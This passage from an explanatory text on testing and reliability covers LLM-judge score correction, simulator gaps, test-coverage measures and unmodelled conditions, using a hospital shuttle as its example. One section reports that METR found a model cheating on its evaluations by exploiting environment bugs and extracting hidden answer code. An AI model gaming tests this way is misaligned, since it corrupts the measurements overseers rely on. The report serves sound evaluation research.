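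A checker can err in the other direction too, by reporting failures that did not happen. The shuttle's developer can deal with these by reviewing every alarm, because alarms should be few. That is impractical when a language model marks thousands of answers, many of them wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, therefore correct the score for both kinds of error. If the judge accepts a fraction *q*<sub>1</sub> of right answers, rejects a fraction *q*<sub>0</sub> of wrong ones and accepts a fraction *p̂* overall, the corrected accuracy is

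(*p̂* + *q*<sub>0</sub> − 1)/(*q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1).

A judge that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones gives a score of 60% to a system that is right half the time. The formula corrects this to 50%, but people must label a sample of answers to estimate *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub>. With 200 labelled answers, half of them right, the corrected score has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, even if the judge marks an unlimited number of answers.

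### Scoring rules and broken tests

Sometimes the checker sees exactly what happened but has difficulty deciding how to classify it. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored such attempts.

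| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The interval for the standard method spans a factor of eight, while changing the scoring rule can multiply the estimate by more than twenty. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours, 5 to 40" would not know that another defensible rule gives 71 hours. Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could have done honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with work it avoided. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust, and adds that prompts and task wording can also affect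 how often a model cheats.

The tests may themselves be faulty. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) recommended another coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after an audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Its public set has 731 tasks, so sampling error on the higher score is about 3 percentage points either way. A review by AI agents under human supervision found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a separate review by software engineers found 34.1%.

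Some of the broken tasks reject correct solutions because the tests require details that the instructions omit. Others accept incomplete solutions because the tests check too little, a fault that the engineers found in 9.4% of tasks and the agents in 4.1%. These errors can lower or raise a score, and their net effect is unknown. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some broken tasks, because only 66% to 73% of the tasks were sound. That share may itself be too high, because both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged and counted the other 445 as sound.

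### Simulators that differ from the world

Developers who cannot stage enough real encounters usually simulate them. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, describes the resulting errors. Some failures appear only in the simulator, and engineers waste time on them. Others may carry over only partly to the physical vehicle. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi (2025) tested two driving systems in pure simulation, in two mixtures of simulation and hardware, and on a real small-scale vehicle. The study identified conditions in which failures in one setting did not carry over to another.

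For a safety claim, the dangerous encounters are those that fail in the world but pass in the simulator. If these make up a share *d* of all encounters, then

*p*<sub>world</sub> ≤ *p*<sub>simulator</sub> + *d*.

Ten million clean simulated encounters would reduce the first term to almost nothing but would not change *d*. To measure *d*, the developer has to run the same encounters in the simulator and on the ground. If the real shuttle fails in none of 1,000 such pairs where the simulated one passes, *d* is at most about 3 in 1,000. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 real encounters, and if the shuttle passed them all, they would establish the same bound on its failure rate without a simulator. The simulator can still help engineers find faults, but it cannot lower the bound unless the developer has other grounds for trusting it.

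Simulation helps more when failures are common and the aim is to estimate an average. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested a robot arm that picks up objects. They took the average score over many simulations and added the average real-minus-simulated difference from 60 paired trials. With unlimited simulations, the variance of this estimate is the variance of a single pair's difference, divided by 60. If real and simulated scores have equal variance and correlation *ρ*, this is 2(1 − *ρ*) times the variance from the real trials alone, so simulation lowers the variance only when *ρ* is above one half.

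The experiments fit this calculation. With a correlation of 0.72, adding 700 simulations narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, a gain equivalent to more than a quarter of the real trials. With a correlation of 0.59, the interval stopped shrinking within 5,000 simulations, although the experiments used up to 50,000. With a correlation near zero, simulations did not narrow the interval.

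A simulator may also be accurate enough for one purpose and not for another. Engineers interviewed at several companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a simulator suitable for testing a vehicle's planning may be unsuitable for testing its perception, because shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour are hard to reproduce. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) allows test results in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, only if the developer has also documented how the simulator was validated. That validation is often hard to verify. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) reviews five frameworks for judging simulators and finds that they rely largely on what suppliers report about their own models. Publishing the paired trials would give outsiders evidence to check.

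### Software that has changed since the test

The software in the vehicle may differ from the tested software even without an update. Companies interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* compress their models to run on the vehicle's hardware, for example by storing numbers less precisely (quantization) or deleting parts of the network (pruning). They then repeat the simulation tests.

One can treat an old version as an imperfect simulator of the new one. The new version's failure rate is at most the old version's failure rate plus the share of encounters in which the new version fails but the old one would not. More tests of the old version can lower only the bound on the first term. Suppose one update in 100 introduces a fault that makes the shuttle fail once in every 100 encounters. Averaged over all updates, this adds 1 failure per 10,000 encounters, which equals the upper bound on the failure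 rate after 30,000 tests without a failure.

Testing each new version on 300 encounters gives a 95% chance of exposing a fault that causes 1 failure in 100 encounters. For a fault that causes 1 failure in 10,000, the same chance requires 30,000 encounters, so developers who release often can realistically catch large deteriorations but not small ones. For small ones, they rely on arguing that the change could not have affected the behaviour in question.

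An operator who rents a model from another company may be unable to keep the version fixed. Chen could not repeat the 4,320 runs because the provider offered no permanent model versions, but could still correct the scores because Chen had recorded every action the agents took. Replaying those actions on a clean database reproduced all 33,402 recorded responses exactly, and the final state of the database showed which runs had really succeeded.

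### Records that omit the kind of failure

Many failure records omit how the system failed. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculated how far this omission can mislead an assessor. Their example is a driverless car's safety monitor, which checks each plan from the main driving software and either allows it or intervenes. A *false positive* is an unnecessary intervention, such as braking when the plan was safe, and a *false negative* is a dangerous plan that the monitor allows. If their probabilities per decision are *P* and *Q*, the failure rate is *P* + *Q*.

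Salako and Muhammad use conservative Bayesian inference, which finds the lowest confidence consistent with what the assessor stated beforehand. The assessor is 90% confident that the monitor meets an engineering target of 1.09 × 10<sup>−10</sup> failures per decision, and wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below a slightly higher bound. Detailed records give the number of each kind of failure, while coarse records give only the total. An assessor with strong prior knowledge can justify a minimum probability for each kind of failure, set at 10<sup>−15</sup> in the example. An assessor with weak prior knowledge can justify a minimum only for the total probability of failure, and so can't rule out that either kind is impossible.

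For *n* decisions with *k*<sub>1</sub> false positives and *k*<sub>2</sub> false negatives, the probability of the detailed record is

*P*<sup>*k*<sub>1</sub></sup> *Q*<sup>*k*<sub>2</sub></sup> (1 − *P* − *Q*)<sup>*n* − *k*<sub>1</sub> − *k*<sub>2</sub></sup>.

The coarse analysis replaces the first two factors with (*P* + *Q*)<sup>*k*</sup>, where *k* is the total number of failures. When there are no failures, both expressions reduce to (1 − *P* − *Q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so all the assessors need the same number of decisions without a failure to reach 95% confidence.

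They begin to differ after one failure. The table shows how many more correct decisions are needed to return to 95% confidence if the monitor fails after about 9 × 10<sup>11</sup> correct decisions.

| Records | Prior knowledge | Further clean decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Weak or strong | About 10<sup>10</sup> |
| Detailed | Strong | About 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Detailed | Weak | No number is enough |

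A fleet of 10,000 cars driving continuously, each making ten such decisions a second, would need about one more day of driving under the coarse analysis and about three more years under the detailed analysis with strong prior knowledge.

The results differ because each analysis has to consider a different worst case. The coarse analysis compares a good monitor that fails at the target rate with a bad one that fails just above the claimed bound. After such a long record these rates differ by less than 1%, so a single failure hardly distinguishes the monitors, and by the paper's formula confidence falls only from 95% to 94.96%. The detailed analysis must also allow for a good monitor that almost never fails in the way just observed. If the failure was a false negative, that monitor had a probability of only 10<sup>−15</sup> of producing it on any one decision, compared with about 10<sup>−10</sup>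 for the bad monitor. The failure shifts the odds towards the bad monitor by a factor of about 110,000, and confidence falls to about 0.02%. With weak prior knowledge, the analysis must even allow for a good monitor that cannot produce a false negative. The failure rules that monitor out, so confidence drops to zero.

The coarse analysis always takes the worst case, but only for the data and statistical model it is given, so it may be less cautious than an assessor believes.

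The finite gap depends heavily on the length of the record. By the same formulas, an assessor with strong prior knowledge, 840 million clean decisions and a claim of 1 failure in a billion would need about 13 billion more after a failure if the records were coarse and 15.5 billion if they were detailed, only about a fifth more. The thousandfold gap appears when the claimed bound is within about 1% of the engineering target. With a record that long, the rule of three would support a bound of 3.3 × 10<sup>−12</sup>, far below the target, and one failure would raise it only to 5.3 × 10<sup>−12</sup>. The requirement for 10<sup>13</sup> more decisions therefore comes from the method's extreme worst case. The result for weak prior knowledge is less sensitive to the record's length, because one failure always reduces confidence to zero.

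Salako and Muhammad also explain how to use coarse records safely. The assessor calculates the confidence for every combination of failures that fits the total, and takes the lowest. Two failures, for instance, might be two false positives, two false negatives or one of each. The results differ because the log doesn't show which combination occurred, and further driving cannot reveal it. The margin of error therefore depends partly on how detailed the log is. To justify a minimum probability for each kind of failure, an assessor also needs earlier logs that distinguish them.

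Investigators cannot always tell which kind of failure occurred, even from a detailed log. Once the car has braked, they can only reconstruct what would have happened otherwise from data recorded before the intervention. Salako and Muhammad assume that these judgements are correct, and list this among the limits of their analysis. They also assume that decisions are independent and that failure probabilities stay constant, although real failures cluster by route and weather. Their results apply only between significant software updates or changes in driving conditions. Their model does not include near misses or differences in severity, so unnecessary braking counts as much as failing to brake for a pedestrian. Their targets are illustrative, and they offer no way to convert failures per decision into injuries per mile.

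## What test coverage measures

Test coverage is the fraction of items on a list that the tests have covered, so its meaning depends on what the list's writer chose to include. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) defines coverage as the extent to which a verification activity has satisfied its objectives, which leaves the choice of objectives to whoever plans the activity. The shuttle's 30,000 test encounters could cover 100% of the kinds of weather on one list and less than 1% of the combinations of conditions on another. Both figures would be correct, but a reader would need to see the lists to interpret them.

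### Code coverage

For ordinary software, the list of what tests must cover usually comes from the program itself. Suppose the shuttle's program contains the rule "if a person is in the path *and* within braking distance, *or* someone has pressed the emergency button, then brake". *Statement coverage* requires every statement to run at least once, so one test in which the shuttle brakes is enough. *Decision coverage* requires the whole rule to be true in one test and false in another, which takes two tests. *Condition/decision coverage* also requires each of the three conditions to be true in some test and false in another. Two tests are still enough, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false. But a program with "or" mistyped in place of "and" would also pass both tests, because it too would brake in the first and not in the second.

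*Modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC, would catch that mistake. The tester must show that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay fixed. Four tests do this for the shuttle's rule:

| Person in path | Within braking distance | Button pressed | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Brake |
| No | Yes | No | Continue |
| Yes | No | No | Continue |
| Yes | No | Yes | Brake |

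The first two rows differ only in whether a person is in the path, the first and third only in the distance, and the last two only in the button. The mistyped program would fail the second test because it would brake. The number of tests grows roughly in proportion to the number of conditions, while the number of possible combinations doubles with each new condition.

The aviation standard DO-178B required modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for the most critical software, whose failure could prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. Some in the industry complained that MC/DC was expensive and found few important errors, but companies kept their test data private. Dupuy and Leveson (2000) therefore tried it on about 6,000 lines of attitude control software for a scientific satellite, in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*. They first tested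 the software against its specification, then measured what those tests had missed, which was mostly error handling. For instance, the software could switch between two magnetometers, but neither had failed in any test, so the switching code had never run.

The extra tests needed for MC/DC took about 40% of the total testing time. They found important errors that the first round had missed and that condition/decision coverage could not have found. Dupuy and Leveson caution that one program cannot settle the dispute, and that MC/DC is not directly connected to a system's safety requirements.

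Coverage measured against a program's existing code doesn't account for missing code. Tests could have run every statement in the Therac-25's software without revealing that it apparently had no check for a mismatch between beam and turntable. They might also have missed the race condition that caused the Tyler overdoses, because an ordinary treatment could run the same statements in a harmless order.

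Code coverage is even less informative for a trained neural network. The program performs much the same arithmetic on every image, and the network's output depends on numerical weights learned from data. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that for most of the networks tested, one randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, the small computing units that make up a network's layers.

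### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed listing the neurons instead. *Neuron coverage* is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example in which raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 lowers the same test's coverage from 67% to 17%.

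Pei and colleagues' DeepXplore tool altered images both to activate more neurons and to make similar networks disagree. It found thousands of errors. One steering network correctly turned left on a bend but turned right, into the guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker. Since the tool searched for disagreement as well as coverage, its success doesn't show that the coverage helped. Pei and colleagues wrote that high neuron coverage alone might not produce many errors.

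To test whether neuron coverage is linked to finding errors, Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 sets of altered test images for eight networks, varying the coverage, and counted how many images made a network err. Of 64 correlations between coverage and the number of errors, only two were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less realistic. The researchers warn against generating tests to maximise coverage, though they don't call the measure useless. Their study counted only errors caused by deliberate small alterations to images, so it is weaker evidence about other faults.

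Later measures divide each neuron's output range into sections or look at groups of neurons. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) includes a version of MC/DC among these measures. A 2023 measure called NLC uses no thresholds and instead calculates how much neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) argues that NLC lacks the properties of a coverage measure. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger set tests everything the smaller one did.

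NLC's designers chose to ignore any test that would lower the score, which makes the score depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score for one network was 10.4% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so a developer cannot turn it into a percentage or use it to decide when to stop testing. Kim and colleagues think a continuous measure without these faults may be possible. For now, the developer needs thresholds to get a finite list, and has to choose them somewhat arbitrarily.

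Kim and colleagues also object to judging coverage by the number of faults found, because a few extreme tests may reveal many faults while leaving ordinary cases untested. This is a fair defence of coverage as a description of the tests, but a developer who offers neuron coverage as evidence of safety still has to explain why activating more neurons should make an accident less likely.

### Combinations of conditions

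Another approach is to list the conditions the system will meet. Suppose the shuttle's developer names ten, such as light, road surface and type of road user, and gives each five possible values. There are 5<sup>10</sup> = 9,765,625 full combinations, far too many to stage. But there are 45 ways to choose two conditions, each with 25 pairs of values, so there are only 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs.

Each test covers 45 pairs of values, one for each choice of two of the ten conditions. Any two conditions have 25 possible pairs of values, so at least 25 tests are necessary. A set of tests that includes every pair is called a *covering array*. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that the smallest possible size is generally unknown, but a developer can easily construct one with 45 tests for the shuttle. The developer starts with a known arrangement of 25 tests that covers every pair of values for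 any two of five conditions, then makes each of the other five conditions a copy of one of the first five. This covers everything except unequal values of a condition and its copy. Another 20 tests, one for each ordered pair of different values, cover those by giving the first value to all five original conditions and the second to all their copies.

Reaching 100% *pairwise coverage* therefore takes 45 of the nearly ten million possible tests. The table shows how much of the longer lists those 45 tests could cover, and how much 30,000 tests would typically cover if the developer picked every value at random with equal chances.

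| Conditions combined | Combinations on the list | Covered by 45 tests | Covered by 30,000 random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,125 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 15,000 | At most 36% | 100% |
| 4 | 131,250 | At most 7% | 100% |
| 6 | 3,281,250 | At most 0.3% | 85% |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | At most 0.0005% | 0.3% |

Pairwise tests can miss any fault that needs three particular values together. If the shuttle fails to stop only for a wheelchair user, at dusk, on a wet road, the tests might include every pair of these conditions but never all three. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that in a web server, a single value triggered about 40% of the failures, an interaction between two values triggered another 30%, and interactions among three brought the total to almost 90%. Pairwise tests would have missed up to 30% of those failures. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for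 Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs exposed more than 90% of software failures, but recommends adding random tests because some faults may need larger combinations.

It is uncertain how far these percentages apply to trained networks, whose errors can depend on small changes within what testers treat as a single value. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains that testers must split continuous conditions into a finite number of values. If "dusk" includes everything from sunset to near darkness, a test just after sunset counts as covering dusk, even if the shuttle's cameras stop recognising people twenty minutes later.

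The same paper defines combinatorial coverage as the proportion of *valid* combinations that appear in the tests. Excluding impossible combinations, such as snow in a heatwave, is reasonable. But each exclusion leaves fewer combinations to cover, so a developer could also raise the figure by declaring an awkward combination impossible.

### Scenarios, operating conditions and hazards

Static conditions don't describe how an encounter unfolds, so vehicle developers also write scenarios. A scenario for the shuttle might begin as a sentence, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked ambulance". A *logical scenario* gives ranges for the pedestrian's speed, the gap and the light, and a *concrete scenario* fixes one value for each, so developers can run it as a test. In *scenario-based testing*, developers choose challenging scenarios from the operational design domain and run them in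 simulation, on a test track or on the road, instead of waiting for the vehicle to meet them by chance.

Scenario coverage is the share of listed scenarios that have at least one test, and ODD coverage is the same share for listed operating conditions. Both depend on how finely the developer divides the list. One test in drizzle covers rain completely if the shuttle's ODD has a single entry for it, but only a fifth of the entries if the ODD lists five bands of rainfall. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) gives this arbitrariness as one reason why coverage is a poor rule for deciding when to stop testing.

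A list of hazards is more closely connected to injuries. As Salako and Muhammad explain, the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 requires developers to rate hazardous events by their severity, how often people are exposed to them and how far someone can control them. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that are dangerous even when nothing has broken, such as a camera system that works as designed but can't recognise a pedestrian in low sun. Hazard coverage is the share of identified hazards for which the developer has tests. This figure can also mislead, because developers can list a hazard and still badly underestimate it, as AECL did in its fault tree.

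### A covered cell can still be dangerous

Each entry on a list of conditions or scenarios is a *cell*. A cell counts as covered after one test, but one test gives almost no information about how often the system fails there. If the shuttle passes its only test with a wheelchair user in the dark, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in that cell is 95%, because a shuttle that failed 19 times out of 20 would still pass a single test one time in 20. Ten passes without a failure lower the bound to 26%, and about 300 lower it to 1%.

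Zhao and colleagues point out that even full coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown. To estimate that risk with the operational profile formula, an assessor needs each cell's failure rate and its share of real use. A developer should therefore report tests, failures and field exposure for each cell. The table gives these figures for an invented record of 30,000 tests and one failure, where the shuttle service expects 200,000 encounters a year.

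| Cell | Tests | Failures | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Field encounters per year | Yearly failures at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On foot, light and dry | 24,000 | 0 | 1 in 8,000 | 140,000 | 17 |
| On foot, dark or wet | 5,400 | 1 | 1 in 1,100 | 50,000 | 44 |
| Wheelchair, light and dry | 599 | 0 | 1 in 200 | 8,000 | 40 |
| Wheelchair, dark or wet | 1 | 0 | 95 in 100 | 2,000 | 1,900 |

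Coverage is 100%, since the developer has tested all four cells. Calculated without separating the cells, the upper bound is about 1 failure in 6,300 encounters, but this assumes that the tests resemble real use. The last cell received 1 test in 30,000, although it accounts for 1 field encounter in 100. To be 95% confident in separate bounds for all four cells at once, the developer would have to calculate each at 98.75% confidence. Weighted by exposure, these bounds add up to about 1 failure in 94 encounters.

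If the developer had moved 1,000 of the first cell's tests to the last cell and again seen no failures there, coverage would still be 100%, but the combined bound would be about 1 in 1,300.

These bounds assume that tests within a cell are independent and as varied as real encounters in that cell. Developers often choose harder variants on purpose. If they know how often each variant occurs in real use and in the tests, they can still estimate the failure rate by *importance sampling*, which weights each result by the ratio of the first frequency to the second.

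Once the shuttle is in service, the operator can add the failures and encounters recorded in each cell. The worked example in Salako and Muhammad's paper suggests how specific such a record should be. Its cell covers a car's safety monitor on dry urban roads by day, at junctions with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second and with version 5.2 of the software. The record contains 50,000 decisions, including two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. The upper bound on the rate of missed dangers alone is about 1 in 7,900 decisions. In the paper's sample log, the car's speed goes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres per second and back within three decisions, so one approach to an obstacle falls into two cells. Unless the developer sets a rule for such cases in advance, it can choose after a failure which cell to count the failure in.

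With a fixed number of tests, dividing them into finer cells loosens the bound for each cell. If the developer spread 30,000 clean tests evenly over 100 cells, each would have 300 tests and a bound of only 1 in 100. Four large cells allow tighter bounds but can hide a dangerous difference within a cell, such as that between dusk and darkness.

### Should developers have coverage targets?

A coverage target makes developers look for what they haven't tested. In the satellite study, this led Dupuy and Leveson to the untested error handling and to unreachable code, which they removed. Outsiders can also audit coverage. Given the list and the test records, a regulator can check whether anyone tested the shuttle with a wheelchair user in the rain, without having to accept a probability estimate. The regulator can also object that the list omits a condition, but only if somebody thinks of it.

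Filling the empty cells with easy tests may be the simplest way to meet a coverage target. Harel-Canada and colleagues saw something similar when they altered images of handwritten digits to raise neuron coverage. Coverage rose by about 40%, but the tests exercised a narrower range of outputs, because the network now read 45% of the images as an 8, a digit that activated many neurons.

Targets can also direct effort towards faults that rarely matter. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing many of these may improve safety less than removing a few that often cause failures. However, in a fleet of 10,000 vehicles running continuously, each such fault would cause about two failures a year, so the size of the fleet affects which faults a developer can ignore.

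Supporters of scenario-based testing reply that it finds dangerous faults sooner than ordinary driving. Zhao and colleagues compare the two with a simple model in which the system has one fault and engineers remove it completely if a test exposes it. Suppose the shuttle's encounters are divided into 20 cells, and its fault causes a failure in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, all in one cell. The developer can run 10,000 tests. Tests drawn from ordinary use would miss the fault about 37% of the time. Scenario-based testing would instead run 500 tests in each cell.

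If the faulty cell makes up 1% of ordinary use, 1 in 100 uses there fails, and 500 tests of the cell would miss the fault less than 1% of the time. If it makes up 20% of use, only 1 in 2,000 uses there fails, and 500 tests would miss the fault 78% of the time. In this model, testing cells equally is better when the faulty cell accounts for less than its equal share of use, here 5%, and worse when it accounts for more. The developer doesn't know beforehand which cell is faulty, so there is reason to use both methods, with the scenarios concentrated on rare conditions that engineers have grounds to think are dangerous.

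Zhao and colleagues suggest that the decision to stop testing should depend on how much remaining risk the assessors will accept. For the shuttle, the developer could decide that wheelchair encounters in the dark or wet may add at most 1 failure per 100,000 encounters of all kinds. Those encounters make up 1% of use, so showing that they meet this limit would take about 3,000 tests in that cell without a failure. The same limit for people on foot in good conditions would take 210,000 tests, because those encounters are 70 times as common. But the shuttle could pass all 3,000 tests and still fail wheelchair users in the dark or wet once in every 1,000 encounters, so the developer should also set a maximum failure rate for each cell.

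## Failures that appear only in conditions nobody modelled

A limit on the failure rate in each cell protects people only in the cells somebody has listed. An *unmodelled condition* is one that affects how the system behaves but is missing from the test specification, the data and the simulator. Suppose the hospital gives some patients foil blankets in winter for the trip between buildings. The shuttle finds people mainly by lidar, which measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects, and creased foil reflects most of that light away from the sensor. The software discards the few scattered returns as noise, and the shuttle drives on. None of the developer's lists mentions clothing, every test dummy wore a cotton gown, and the simulator gives all pedestrians the same reflectivity.

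A rare condition that the developer has listed is a different problem, because anyone who reads the test record can see how little it was tested and ask for more tests. For example, the developer tested with a wheelchair user in the dark or wet only once in 30,000 encounters.

A shift in the operational profile is also easier to handle. If the hospital opens a rehabilitation ward and wheelchair users rise from 5% of encounters to 20%, the shuttle's overall failure rate worsens from 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 4,800. The developer can calculate this beforehand from each group's failure rate.

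A deliberate attacker can find a condition that makes the system fail and then create it, so how often the condition occurred in the past is a poor guide to how often it will occur. Someone who learned about the foil could step in front of the shuttle wearing a foil blanket every day. The 2019 version of the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2019) excluded intentional alteration of a system but included misuse that a developer could reasonably foresee.

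### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

The current version of the standard (ISO, 2022) covers hazards caused by an inadequate specification or inadequate component performance. The foil blanket involves both, since nobody specified it and lidar detects it poorly. The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
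|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a person on foot in daylight | Area 2: a wheelchair user in the dark or wet |
| Unknown | Area 4: a visitor with balloons, for whom the shuttle would stop | Area 3: a patient in a foil blanket |

Ansys' *What is SOTIF* explains that the aim is to reduce the number of unknown hazardous scenarios, especially by discovering them. If a nurse reports the foil problem, it moves from Area 3 to Area 2, but patients are no safer until engineers fix it, which moves it to Area 1.

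A condition that nobody modelled may still have been known to someone. The company that made the lidar may have known about foil for years. Engineers can also know about a condition and still leave it out of the software and the tests.

Area 3 is the hardest to assess because nobody can list its contents. ISO's draft of the standard covers it in a separate chapter from the one on whether the remaining risk from known scenarios is acceptable. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that industry standards concentrate on specifically identified hazards and carry over assumptions from vehicles with a human supervisor. That supervisor used to deal with many things that nobody had written down. Koopman and Widen write that without a human driver, safety engineers have far more to consider, especially in an open world.

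### Why more tests may not help

The argument against relying on tests alone is that they can miss failures their developers did not model. Developers generate tests from a description of the world, such as a list of conditions or a simulator. When a failure depends on a factor that the description omits, the tests hold that factor fixed, so no number of them will reveal the failure.

Let *w* be the share of real encounters in which the omitted factor is present, *q* the failure rate when it is present and *p*<sub>0</sub> the failure rate when it is absent. Then

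*p*<sub>field</sub> = (1 − *w*)*p*<sub>0</sub> + *wq*.

*w* is zero in the tests, so the results give information only about *p*<sub>0</sub>. Suppose foil blankets appear in 1 of every 2,000 real encounters and the shuttle always fails to stop for them. Even if it never fails otherwise, its field failure rate is 1 in 2,000, five times the claimed bound of 1 in 10,000. At 200,000 encounters a year, that is about 100 failures.

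If the developer ran 3 million tests without a failure instead of 30,000, the upper bound on the failure rate in test conditions would fall to 1 in a million, but the failure rate in the field would still be 1 in 2,000.

### Ways to find what the description omits

A developer can answer the first premise with field trials, because the shuttle's encounters then come from the hospital itself. If each encounter independently has a 1 in 2,000 chance of involving foil, 6,000 encounters give a 95% chance of at least one with foil. On average, 30,000 encounters would include 15 with foil, and the chance of none is about 3 in 10 million. A developer who has collected 30,000 encounters this way has a good reply to the argument.

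But the independence assumption can easily fail. A trial that runs from May to September would include no blankets, however many encounters it covered. Field trials also expose patients to the failures they are meant to find, so the developer needs a safety driver and then has to study what the driver prevented.

In *shadow running*, a person drives the shuttle while the software calculates what it would have done, and engineers look for places where the two differ. This avoids the danger, but engineers can't see the consequences of the software's choices because it doesn't control the shuttle. They also need to select a few of the many recordings, and a rule that saves only encounters in which the software detected a person would discard those in which it missed one.

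Randomised tests and search-based tests, in which a program looks for settings that make the system fail, challenge the third premise because they can find combinations that no engineer would have chosen. But if they vary only the ten listed conditions, they will never include foil. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, makes this objection to simulation and closed-course testing in general, writing that each "only tests things you have thought of".

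The objection is weaker when tests alter the sensor data directly. If the shuttle's engineers randomly delete lidar returns from simulated pedestrians, they may reproduce the effect of foil without thinking of foil. Koopman describes a similar approach in which testers insert abnormal values among the ordinary ones in messages between a robot's components. In one case, an infinite joint angle made a robot's arm windmill dangerously. Such tests can expose a weakness, but they don't show how often real conditions will trigger it. They can also waste engineers' time on inputs that never occur.

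Developers also use software to search for gaps. Kodiak, which develops driverless trucks, says it built an AI tool called BreakPoint because brute-force testing is infeasible. The company says its risk assessment penalises missing evidence and directs the company towards unexplored scenarios. That gives engineers a reason to look for gaps, but an outsider would want to know whether BreakPoint can propose factors missing from the simulator.

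An *anomaly detector* is meant to limit the harm instead. It compares each input with the training data and makes the vehicle slow down or signal for help when the input is unlike that data. If the detector catches a fraction *a* of the foil encounters and the shuttle then stops in time, the failure rate falls from *wq* to (1 − *a*)*wq*. The detector must catch more than 80% of them to bring the rate below 1 in 10,000. If it also stops the shuttle in 1% of ordinary encounters, the hospital will have about 2,000 unnecessary stops a year, compared with about 100 encounters with foil.

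The developer can measure *a* only for the surprises it thinks of planting. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, writes that machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so getting a system to request help when it needs it is far from a solved problem. Some of those situations are made up of ordinary things. His example is a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. The car should stop, give way and drive on if the pole is fixed in the ground, but if a construction worker is holding the pole, it should wait until the worker turns the sign round. The foil blanket poses a different difficulty, because it produces so few returns that the path may look empty, which is a familiar situation for the shuttle.

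The developer could also narrow the ODD. Once someone has identified the foil, the developer can exclude it or the hospital can buy other blankets. Limits on place and speed can also remove conditions that nobody has identified. A shuttle confined to a staff-only tunnel would meet no patients in foil. A shuttle limited to walking pace would still fail to stop for one, but the collision would be less serious.

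### Estimating what remains unseen

Nobody can list the unknown conditions, but a field trial can give some idea of how often they occur. Suppose the developer observes 4,000 encounters at the hospital and sorts them into kinds, including unusual ones such as a dropped tray or a dog on the path. Twelve kinds appear exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is

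*N*<sub>1</sub>/*n* = 12/4,000 = 0.3%,

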